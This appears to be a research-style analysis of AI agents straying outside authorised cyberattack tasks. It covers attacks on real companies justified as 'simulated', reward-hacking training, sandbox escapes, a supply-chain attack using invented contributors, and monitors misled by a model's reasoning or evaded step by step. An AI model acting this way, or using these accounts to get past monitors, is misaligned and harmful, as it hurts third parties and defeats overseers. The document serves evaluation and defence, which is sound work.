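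AISI found the problem in more models. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven on edited versions of the same transcript. Six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception, though perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The result also depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

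The answers and the attacks came from separate continuations, so these models weren't necessarily attacking just after admitting the harm. Many may never have considered the harm at all. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11–57% of the runs that led to an attack, depending on the model. A vetted user who asks her model beforehand whether it understands the scope may get a good answer that has little influence on what the model does six hours later.

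### Asking the model and looking inside it

Follow-up questions take less work than re-runs, but the answers depend on how the investigator asks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. An honest report of a settled belief shouldn't depend on who will read it, so the model may have held back some of its concerns from people. Anthropic considers the effect modest, and the word "private" might also have encouraged the model to speculate more.

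The research model was more willing to admit fault. Anthropic told it that it had accepted signs of a simulation while explaining away signs of reality, and asked whether this was biased. It conceded the point at least partly every time and fully in 60% of answers, and in 28% it also changed its mind about the internet. The question was leading, so some of this may have been agreeableness. The model was also poor at acting on its own principles. In 225 of 300 answers to another question, it said it wouldn't proceed if it knew the target was real, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

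Anthropic also used two tools to look for beliefs that the models hadn't written down. Both analyze activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. This could reflect unspoken doubt, but the difference is small.

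The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written explanation. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the explanation suggested that the environment was real. The tool also found stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model claimed to be harmless. One explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

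A benign reading of that phrase is that the tool was only describing the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that its environment was simulated and probably would have continued afterwards. In the research model, the same signal appeared in ten of the 210 answers that ended with the model continuing, and did not appear reliably in those where it chose to stop. This is slight evidence against the benign reading, though ten answers aren't many. The tool can also produce made-up content, and Anthropic regards the evidence as inconclusive.

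These findings led Anthropic to revise its July account, in which the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

The earlier claim fails in a different way for each model. Opus 4.7 believed the company was real, so its error was about permission. The research model's belief in a simulation did affect its behaviour, but it had reached that belief through one-sided reasoning. The claim is weakest for Mythos 5, which often carried on after saying that the target might be real, though Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. There may be no clear answer to whether Mythos 5 "really" believed in the simulation, but an investigator can still classify the upload as reckless.

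Despite these contradictions, Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers more than the re-runs or the internal readings, because researchers have more experience with the first two. That seems like too much trust in Mythos 5's case. Re-runs have the advantage of not requiring the model to know or report its own motives.

### Biased reasoning and its possible causes

Anthropic uses the term biased reasoning for selectively interpreting evidence in ways that justify what the model is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer. One was that he must be an AI agent because his project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, although human programmers keep such files too. All the invalid arguments they observed favoured the conclusion that he was simulated, whereas errors from simple incompetence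 should support both conclusions. Mythos 5 used these invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The same kind of reasoning can persuade a monitor that reads it.

Anthropic built 12 scenarios to measure the tendency and scored each model from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, compared with 1 for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, while most older models scored between 5 and 7. By this measure, Mythos 5 was not unusually biased, so something else must help explain why it went so far. Persistence or greater ability may have contributed.

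In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic found that models argued their way around rules, in mild forms, in about 2–4% of these training episodes. Most often, the model recognised a rule but reasoned that the tests wouldn't check it. The rate didn't rise as training went on, and for Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% to 2.0%. This suggests that reinforcement learning didn't teach models the habit, since consistently rewarding it should have made it more frequent.

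A narrower pattern looks more like the incident. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was simulated. It once used a colleague's credit card without clear authorisation because it was in "a sandbox anyway". These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. The websites in those tasks were in fact fake. Anthropic suggests that long practice in simulations may make models more likely to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This pattern also became rarer during Mythos 5's training, so it can't be the whole explanation.

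The strongest evidence concerns training that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5. Anthropic had prepared tasks that were impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, with a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and early evidence suggested that the tasks might make models lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training, where the median bias score was 6, and continued training with a broader set of such tasks. The median fell to 2, compared with 4 for the released model. Both models came from the same checkpoint, so the difference is better evidence that the tasks reduced bias than a comparison between separate models would be.

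Unlike its rival, the released version was also trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic doesn't report a separate test of that penalty, but a model that has learned to ask fewer questions is presumably also less likely to ask whether a machine it has just found belongs to the client.

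## Simulated exercises: how often models exceed an authorised attack task

A re-run begins with hours of earlier decisions in the transcript, so it gives little idea of how often a model would leave its scope in the first place. To measure that, evaluators start the model on a fresh task in a fully simulated environment.

The user asks for an attack on a particular target and states what is in scope. The evaluator ensures that the task can be solved only by going outside that scope. In the penetration tester's case, the client's web server would have no flaw that lets her in, but a neighbouring machine would. The model can report that it found no way in, or it can attack the neighbouring machine, which is simulated, so the attack harms nobody. The user requested only an attack on the web server, so attacking the other machine should be the model's own choice. The evaluator can count how often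 the model does this without judging how dangerous its code is.

### Anthropic's copies of the summer's incidents

For its September assessment, Anthropic built three scenarios that imitate the real incidents. A language model acting as an automated auditor sets up each exercise, makes up the output of the tested model's commands and plays anyone that model contacts. Anthropic has released a version of this system as Petri.

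The first scenario is a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet, where the only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a backdoored package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. It reports 150 runs, apparently for each model.

In the second scenario, the model gets ordinary work instead of an authorised attack. The tasks involve software engineering, data engineering and machine learning, or running software systems, and the model can't finish them without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it works in. Here Anthropic counted concrete attempts to cross the sandbox's boundary.

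| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models in both scenarios, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 escaped the sandbox more often. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, but they clearly improved on the older Opus and Sonnet models only in the sandbox. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, has a lower rate in the capture-the-flag exercise than Opus 5. The nine-point gap could just about be due to chance. A more capable model may also find it easier to invent a convincing false identity, which would raise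 its rate even if it were no more willing to do harm.

The third scenario is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic tells the model that it is in a cyber evaluation and that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability doesn't count. The task has no honest solution. To get the flag, the model has to break into a simulated package manager, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, steal the access token that the dataset exposes and use it to read private data. It can also find a message board where other agents have left instructions for the attack. Anthropic kept the exploits simple so the exercise would measure willingness more than skill.

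None of the eight models in the table attacked Hugging Face in any version of this scenario. That is surprising for Mythos 5, given its 82% rate in the capture-the-flag exercise. The warning that an unrelated exploit wouldn't count may partly explain the difference, since it gave the model less to gain by cheating. This scenario also required a longer and more specific chain of attacks, whereas any of several harmful acts counted in the capture-the-flag exercise.

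### A model trained to exploit rewards

One model, a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave, attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%).

The training tested whether such behaviour might come from reward hacking, in which a model undergoing reinforcement learning earns the reward for a task without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the test that checks its work. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its real training environments that models had already exploited in this way or that reviewers had found to be exploitable.

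The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would do harm to get them. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked both internal and third-party systems. It also tampered with its own reward function, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building biological weapons, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

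The comparison with the earlier version is fairly strong evidence that the training caused the change, since both versions started from the same model. The comparison alone can't show whether the environments had to be exploitable to cause it, or whether training on 80 sound ones would also have made the model somewhat more aggressive. It seems less likely that sound environments would have had this effect, because the new behaviour looked so much like the cheating that the exploitable ones had rewarded.

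It is less clear how much this explains about the models that customers use, though they have probably had some exposure to the same problem. When Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and it has acknowledged that it missed other flawed environments. It suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ so much in the sandbox scenario, but hasn't confirmed this. Mythos 5 doesn't fit this explanation well. If rewarded cheating were the main cause of its behaviour, it might be expected to attack the simulated Hugging Face at least a few times, since the deliberately trained model did so often. Anthropic doesn't think that cheating in training is the only cause.

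### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. It looked for one kind of deviation, a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker puts malicious code into software that the target will later install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested attack of this kind, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. On 28 September, AISI reported on its own site that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models.

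The percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those counts are right, the difference between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model, after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, proposed attacking something outside the evaluation. It chose a third-party program, studied it and wrote malicious code for it. It then invented several contributors. Some made harmless improvements to win the reviewer's trust, and others posted supportive comments, until the reviewer accepted the malicious change. Few of these steps would look dangerous by themselves, and a filter for exploit code might well miss a polite comment from a false account.

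AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope more clearly to the listed, local parts of the environment, but Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. According to Punto Informatico, Astra also attacked in some cases where the instructions said there was no internet connection, and justified the attacks by claiming they weren't dangerous or weren't forbidden.

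Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

It would be hard to call the resulting attack user-directed, because general encouragement isn't the same as knowingly accepting a particular attack. Whoever set up the automatic reply still deserves some of the blame, because it turned a useful safeguard into encouragement to proceed. A penetration tester who leaves a model running overnight could easily make the same mistake, for instance by setting her software to answer every question with "continue".

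OpenAI's own evaluations ranked the two models in the opposite order. Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol did, and it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be correct, because most coding tasks presumably give a model no reason to attack an outside project. A model could therefore behave better across thousands of them and worse in the particular situation AISI created. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to a customer who wants help with ordinary programming, while AISI's exercise is closer to what a vetted red team does, especially when the team's first attempts have failed.

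### Provocation and impossible tasks

Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor tries to bring out misconduct. The auditor also responds to what each model does, so two models may face quite different versions of the same exercise. This makes it risky to rank models whose rates are only a few points apart.

An out-of-scope attack may also be provoked, rather than entirely the model's own idea. Anthropic lists ambiguous authorisation among the conditions that can elicit harmful actions. If the auditor, playing the user, hints that attacking the neighbouring machine might be allowed, the resulting attack is partly a response to the hint. In the Hugging Face scenario, the notes on the message board suggest the attack and explain how to carry it out. A model that follows them still chooses to leave its scope, but the exercise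 doesn't show that it would have come up with the attack without them. An evaluator who wants to measure model-initiated harm should therefore record what the simulated user and other agents wrote before each deviation.

Impossible tasks inflate the rates in another way. A model that can solve its task legitimately may never have to choose between giving up and leaving its scope. As an illustration, a model might stray in 31% of impossible tasks and never in others. It would then stray in about 1.6% of all tasks if 5% were impossible, and in 15.5% if half were. Anthropic doesn't know how often its test conditions arise in deployment, and the share of impossible tasks probably varies a lot between customers. A team that tests well-defended systems will face many more impossible tasks than one that confirms known flaws.

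Models also misbehave when they have a legitimate alternative. In July, AISI published results from ordinary cyber tests with clear rules and an intended solution, in which nobody prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards these as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. In one of the most serious attempts, however, a configuration error had left the task without a solution, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure.

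### When the model is right that nothing is real

In every run where a Claude model did something severely harmful in the capture-the-flag scenario, it had expressed a belief that the situation was at least partly fake. In 76% of its severely harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people were bots or actors. Each time, it was right that there were no real victims. Messages from the auditor's simulated people can reveal the simulation because they sound as though a language model wrote them.

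A correct guess doesn't put the target in scope. But it does make the attack weaker evidence of what the model would do to a real company. The overall rate combines two separate tendencies:

P(harm) = P(fake) × P(harm | fake) + P(real) × P(harm | real)

Here P(fake) is the chance that the model decides its surroundings are fake, and P(harm | fake) is the chance that it then does something harmful. The other two terms cover runs in which it believes its surroundings are real. Anthropic observed no severe harm in those runs, so its rates come entirely from the first product. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 decided that the setting was fake less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm when they decided that it was.

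If a model recognises half of its simulations as fake and attacks in 60% of those runs, its attack rate is 30%. On a client's real network, it might mistake its surroundings for a simulation in only one job in 50, and the rate would fall to 1.2%. This argument offers little reassurance about Mythos 5, which kept calling its surroundings simulated while it was on the real internet. Its P(fake) may be nearly as high on a client's network as in Anthropic's exercise.

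Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave better, because a model that suspects its own conduct is being tested has more reason to hold back. The same clue could instead lead it to think it is playing a game without victims, which would give it less reason to do so. AISI considers the main limitation of its Astra results to be that the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Low rates are difficult to interpret for the same reason. Mythos 5.1 may have made no escape attempts because it respects boundaries, or partly because it could tell what the exercise was for.

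The problem seems to be getting worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. The newer model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Equal scores could therefore hide worse behaviour when the model doesn't detect a test.

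### Why the rates don't form a ranking

The same model can look safe in one exercise and alarming in another. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in AISI's September simulation but cheated in 11.4% of the July tests. Opus 4.7's rate was 9.1% in those tests, 22% in Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, 48% in the sandbox and zero in the Hugging Face scenario.

Much of this comes from what the evaluators count. For its July tests, AISI defined cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Searching the internet for the answer would qualify, although it may harm nobody. Anthropic's capture-the-flag figure includes only severe harm, though a single false identity is enough, whereas AISI's September figure includes only completed attacks. Ranking Mythos 5's 82% above Astra's 29.2% would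 mean comparing different acts, committed under different instructions and with different amounts of provocation. Comparisons within one test design, such as Astra against Sol in AISI's simulation, are much more reliable.

Even in simulated exercises, evaluators can mistake a difference in skill for a difference in willingness. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reports that in AISI's latest published exercise, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. That exercise measured whether the models could reach their goal, not whether they stayed in bounds. But if Sol had been as willing as Astra to attack an outside project in September, it would probably have completed fewer attacks. Evaluators can separate willingness from skill by reporting attempts as well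 as completions, or by making the forbidden attack easy enough for any of the models to carry out, as Anthropic did with its simulated Hugging Face.

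## Which monitors notice a deviation when attacks are permitted

Evaluators can count deviations in a simulated exercise because they built the network and know what every machine in it is for. A monitor on the penetration tester's job has much less information, and since she asked for exploit code, it can't treat that code as a warning. It has to use content-independent signals, which are signs of deviation that don't depend on the output being dangerous. Each of these signals also has innocent causes in security work.

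| Signal | What it can reveal | Innocent cause in security work |
|---|---|---|
| A target or network destination outside the scope baseline | An attack on an outsider, or files leaving the client's network | The web server hands its logins to a service that nobody listed |
| A credential that nobody issued for the task | Use of someone else's access | The tester wants to know how far a leaked password would take an intruder |
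| A new account or identity | Preparation for work outside the task, or for deceiving someone | The client has agreed to a phishing test with an invented sender |
| Concealment | An attempt to keep a step from the user or the monitor | The client wants to know whether its alarms would notice a stealthy intruder |
| A report that contradicts the log | A false claim of success, an omitted step or sabotage | The log is incomplete, or an unreliable exploit worked once and then failed |
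| Stated reasoning | What the model knew about a boundary when it crossed it | The model considers a forbidden step and rejects it |
| Internal activations | Doubts or knowledge that the model didn't write down | The reading reflects the topic of the work, such as a deceptive email for a phishing test |

### Signals in the model's actions and reports

Detecting a connection to an unlisted address takes the least judgement. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881, so a monitor that watched only destinations could have raised the alarm before the model decided to upload anything.

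Where a model sends its output also matters when the content is harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public benchmark for training small language models. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model found a weakness in its sandbox and used it to post them on GitHub. A misuse classifier would have found nothing harmful in the post, because the text described a real improvement in training.

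In the Mythos 5 case, a monitor that flagged attempts to register new accounts would have given early warning. The model began trying to register email accounts at about action 85 and published its package at about action 1,400, so a reviewer who saw the first attempt would have had about 1,300 actions to stop it. Few penetration tests need new accounts with outside companies, and the rules of engagement can list the exceptions, so this signal should cause fewer false alarms than most.

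Credentials are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error during ordinary programming work and began searching settings files for other access tokens without asking. A programmer would usually want to stop that search, but a penetration tester may want it. The monitor therefore has to check who owns a credential and where the model uses it. The early version of Opus 4.6 found a password in a file on a stranger's machine, used it to become administrator and then collected more credentials. The same steps would have been a good result on a client's machine.

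Concealment seems to be rare. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) mentions that earlier versions of Mythos Preview actively obfuscated their actions in rare cases. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in any of its four incidents, so a monitor that flagged only concealment would have missed them all. When a model does hide something, it matters from whom. The tester may want the model to avoid setting off her client's alarms, but she has no reason to want it to hide a step from her.

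The most direct way to catch a model describing a failed exploit as working is to compare its final report with the log. The monitor can check whether the claimed test ran and what it returned without understanding the exploit. The monitor needs a log the model can't alter, since METR found faked command results in the Hugging Face transcripts. An omission is weaker evidence than a false statement, because any summary of a night's work leaves most of it out.

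### Three monitors on three incidents

Anthropic tested existing monitors on the transcripts of three of its incidents, leaving out the Opus 4.6 case. It tried its misuse classifiers and the classifier from auto mode, a setting in its programming tool Claude Code. The auto mode classifier checks for harmful actions that the user may not have wanted. Anthropic also tried an offline monitor, which checks transcripts after the event, mainly for catastrophic sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions.

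| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers, judging only the model's actions | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions denied | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, because the model wrote about the harm |
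| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Would probably have missed it |

The misuse classifiers would have stopped all three exercises within the first 7,000 tokens, because one flag is enough to end a session and they flagged the instructions, which described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored the actions alone, the classifiers still flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet. They would therefore have prevented the permitted work along with the incidents, and a reviewer could not have used a flag to tell which attacks were out of bounds.

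Auto mode lets Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each step. A classifier checks each proposed action before it runs, unless a standing rule already allows it. The classifier treats anything the model chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it, and those choices come close to the definition of model-initiated steps.

Anthropic expects that auto mode would have prevented harm in Opus 4.7's case and would have been broadly successful against Mythos 5. In a few re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block and went back to reconnaissance. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

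The high percentages don't show that the classifier could tell permitted attacks from unpermitted ones. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the fictional target before it found the real company, and only about 260 afterward. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 55% covers the whole transcript. If it does, at least three quarters of the denials were for attacks that the exercise allowed, and a penetration tester couldn't work with such a monitor. If it covers only the attack on the company, the test gives no false-alarm rate for permitted work. Anthropic acknowledges that it keeps both auto mode and the misuse classifiers out of cyber evaluations because they flag so much.

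The research model's 7% is probably the most relevant figure for vetted access. Anthropic suggests it arose because the run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise and the classifier was instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. The model attacked the neighbouring machines much as it had attacked its target, and the classifier had no written scope showing where the exemption ended. In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier also didn't see command results. If that was still true in this test, it couldn't see clues in them that the machines belonged to strangers.

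A monitor for a vetted red team needs some exemption for attacks, or it will stop the work. It would be safer to exempt attacks on named targets than a whole type of activity, because the broader exemption covers the neighbouring machine as well as the client's server. In ordinary programming, giving a monitor more context seems to help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a British safety company, inserted into coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

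The share of blocked actions may also understate how effective auto mode could have been. In re-runs, the research model rarely tried to continue its attack after a block, so one early block might have ended the attack. Anthropic doesn't report when the first block would have occurred.

### Why a monitor needs the user's request

The auto-mode classifier originally received only the user's messages and the model's commands. Anthropic removed the model's own messages so that they couldn't influence the classifier into a bad decision, and removed command results mainly because they might contain an attacker's instructions. In tests of other combinations, adding the model's messages and the command results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. When the classifier received only the commands, it let through the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the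 user had plainly asked for.

A monitor with access only to commands can rate how dangerous they are, but it can't distinguish user-directed from model-initiated harm. To do that in the tester's case, it would also need her request and the written scope.

A monitor that sees the user's request can still misjudge what the user authorised. In tests on real programming work, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions in which the model had exceeded its instructions. The second figure is rough because the sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague or unrelated approval as permission. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the model to overwrite the code's shared history.

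The same mistake seems likely in a penetration test, where the transcript begins with broad permission to attack. A monitor could correctly recognise a break-in, find the tester's authorisation and fail to check whether it covers the machine that was broken into.

Anthropic has also tried to separate the two kinds of harm in customers' work. It had a model grade programming sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more for severity, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

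These figures can't be used as deviation rates for vetted users, because Anthropic selected programming sessions in which something had already looked wrong, and people who choose auto mode may give the model different tasks. But the two scales would suit vetted access. High severity is normal in a red team's sessions, so a monitor would have to rely almost entirely on the second scale. The grader would also have to treat "find any route to this data" as an explicit request for some break-ins but not others.

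### When reasoning misleads the monitor

The offline monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it had access to Mythos 5's reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5's biased reasoning had misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted.

The monitor caught the incident with the research model only because the model identified the harm in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the user's messages, commands or results, and Anthropic suggests that the rest of the transcript may not have contained enough evidence of harm. A policy of never reading the reasoning would therefore help with Mythos 5 but fail with the research model.

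Opus 4.7 was a more favourable case. Its reasoning described the company as real, and the monitor flagged about half of its actions during the attack. Seeing that reasoning may have helped the monitor, but the size of any effect is unknown because there is no figure for the same transcript with the reasoning removed.

A model's reasoning can also contain too little evidence to help a monitor. In the early Opus 4.6 transcript, the model raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and questioned whether it had permission in none. Anthropic hasn't reported a monitor's verdict on that transcript, but a monitor that relied on the model stating a concern would have had very little evidence.

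Activations might provide evidence when the written reasoning is misleading or missing. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout page, but the explanation that Anthropic's natural language autoencoder produced from its activations described a real one. In the research model's transcript, the same tool found consistent signs of rationalisation at one point, when the model had established that its internet access was real but was still constructing reasons to continue. These readings are inconclusive and came from an investigation after the event. A penetration tester who uses a model over the internet normally can't see its activations, so she would have to rely on the developer for such readings.

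### Comparing verdicts with and without the reasoning

One way to handle the conflict is to judge each action twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without it. Both versions of the monitor should see the tester's request and the scope baseline. Their verdicts can then differ in informative ways:

- If both flag the action, the monitor should stop it and call a person.
- If only the version without reasoning flags it, the model has offered an explanation that the other version accepted. A reviewer should check that explanation against the request and the scope, as with Mythos 5's claim that the internet was simulated.
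- If only the version with reasoning flags it, the model has written something that its actions don't reveal, as the research model did when it recognised a real company.
- If neither flags it, the action may be fine, or the deviation may lie in a place that neither version can see, such as a function hidden in an exploit.

In the Mythos 5 transcript, the two versions would have disagreed on at least 49% of actions. Such a large gap should have attracted attention even if nobody trusted either verdict. It's less clear how large the gap would be in an honest penetration test, because attacks look worse without the explanations for them and Anthropic hasn't published the same comparison for runs that stayed in scope. Without that comparison, a developer can't know how much disagreement should lead to a review.

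A stricter rule would let the model's reasoning increase suspicion but never remove it. If the model wrote that the neighbouring machine belongs to the tester's client, the monitor would ignore that claim unless the scope baseline, the tester or the machine's owner confirmed it. If the model wrote that the machine probably belongs to someone else, the monitor would act on that immediately. This rule would have protected the offline monitor from Mythos 5's argument without discarding the research model's admission.

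The rule will cause some false alarms, because the model will sometimes be right about a machine that nobody listed. It would also flag a model that considers an unauthorised step and decides against it, unless the monitor checks what the model did next. Running two versions of a monitor on every action takes more computing, though a developer could compare them only on actions that touch a new system or use a new credential.

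Monitors with different purposes may also each miss the same deviation. Anthropic's April risk assessment excluded both honest mistakes and intentional misuse by people, which is reasonable for a study of misaligned models. In the tester's case, though, a misuse monitor might pass the break-in next door because she has permission to attack, while a misalignment monitor might pass it as an honest misreading of her request. Somebody still needs to know about the break-in, so the breach of scope should trigger the alarm.

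### Blocking a step and following a sequence

An offline monitor can't undo the actions it flags. Opus 4.7 downloaded all the email addresses of the real company's users within about 45 actions of discovering the company, and Mythos 5's package was on 15 systems within an hour. After these incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for aggressive attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

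Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but gives no figures. The result is encouraging, though the test was fairly easy because Anthropic built the monitors in response to those same incidents. The monitors also suit sealed exercises, where any contact with the internet is wrong, better than customers' work. A client's web server is usually on the internet already, and the client may be paying the tester to probe boundaries, so a monitor for her work would need a list of what she may probe.

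Blocking individual actions also isn't enough when several steps cause harm together. OpenAI found this during limited internal use of a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, each step could look acceptable by itself, but the sequence got around a control that had already stopped the model. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews all the model's actions in a session and assesses where they are leading. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let it continue after checking.

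The approach would suit the supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra, because a monitor that remembered all the invented contributors might notice that one model had created them.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of past cases. It caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model explored other machines on an internal network and tried and failed to log in to some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI's judgement may be reasonable for an internal research network. On a penetration test, however, the client needs to know about an attempted login on a machine outside the agreed scope, so a monitor with the same threshold would be too lenient.

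Monitors also protect only the runs they cover. OpenAI published its account of the new safeguards, which were for internal use of the long-running model, on 20 July, about a week after agents in its cyber evaluations attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It acknowledged that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those that other companies ran.

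Monitoring of customers has since improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company now monitors for misalignment wherever outside customers use Astra with tools. This should include much of vetted users' agentic work with the model. OpenAI hasn't reported how often the monitor detects a deviation in permitted attack work or stops a legitimate test.

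Both companies' systems leave some doubtful decisions to the user. Auto mode prompts her after three blocks in a row, and OpenAI's monitor lets her resume a paused session. People are often poor at this kind of review. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in which one request for approval contained a clearly dangerous command. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

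A penetration tester with a client would have more reason to be careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own systems, and she would understand the commands better. But dangerous commands are normal in her work, so a wrong one is harder to spot. A pause is more likely to help if the alert shows her what is unusual, for example that the next machine isn't on her list, instead of giving her another command to approve.

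### Reasoning that contains less evidence

Reading a model's reasoning is less useful when the model discloses less there, and models seem to be disclosing less. OpenAI reported that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model card as describing "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models.

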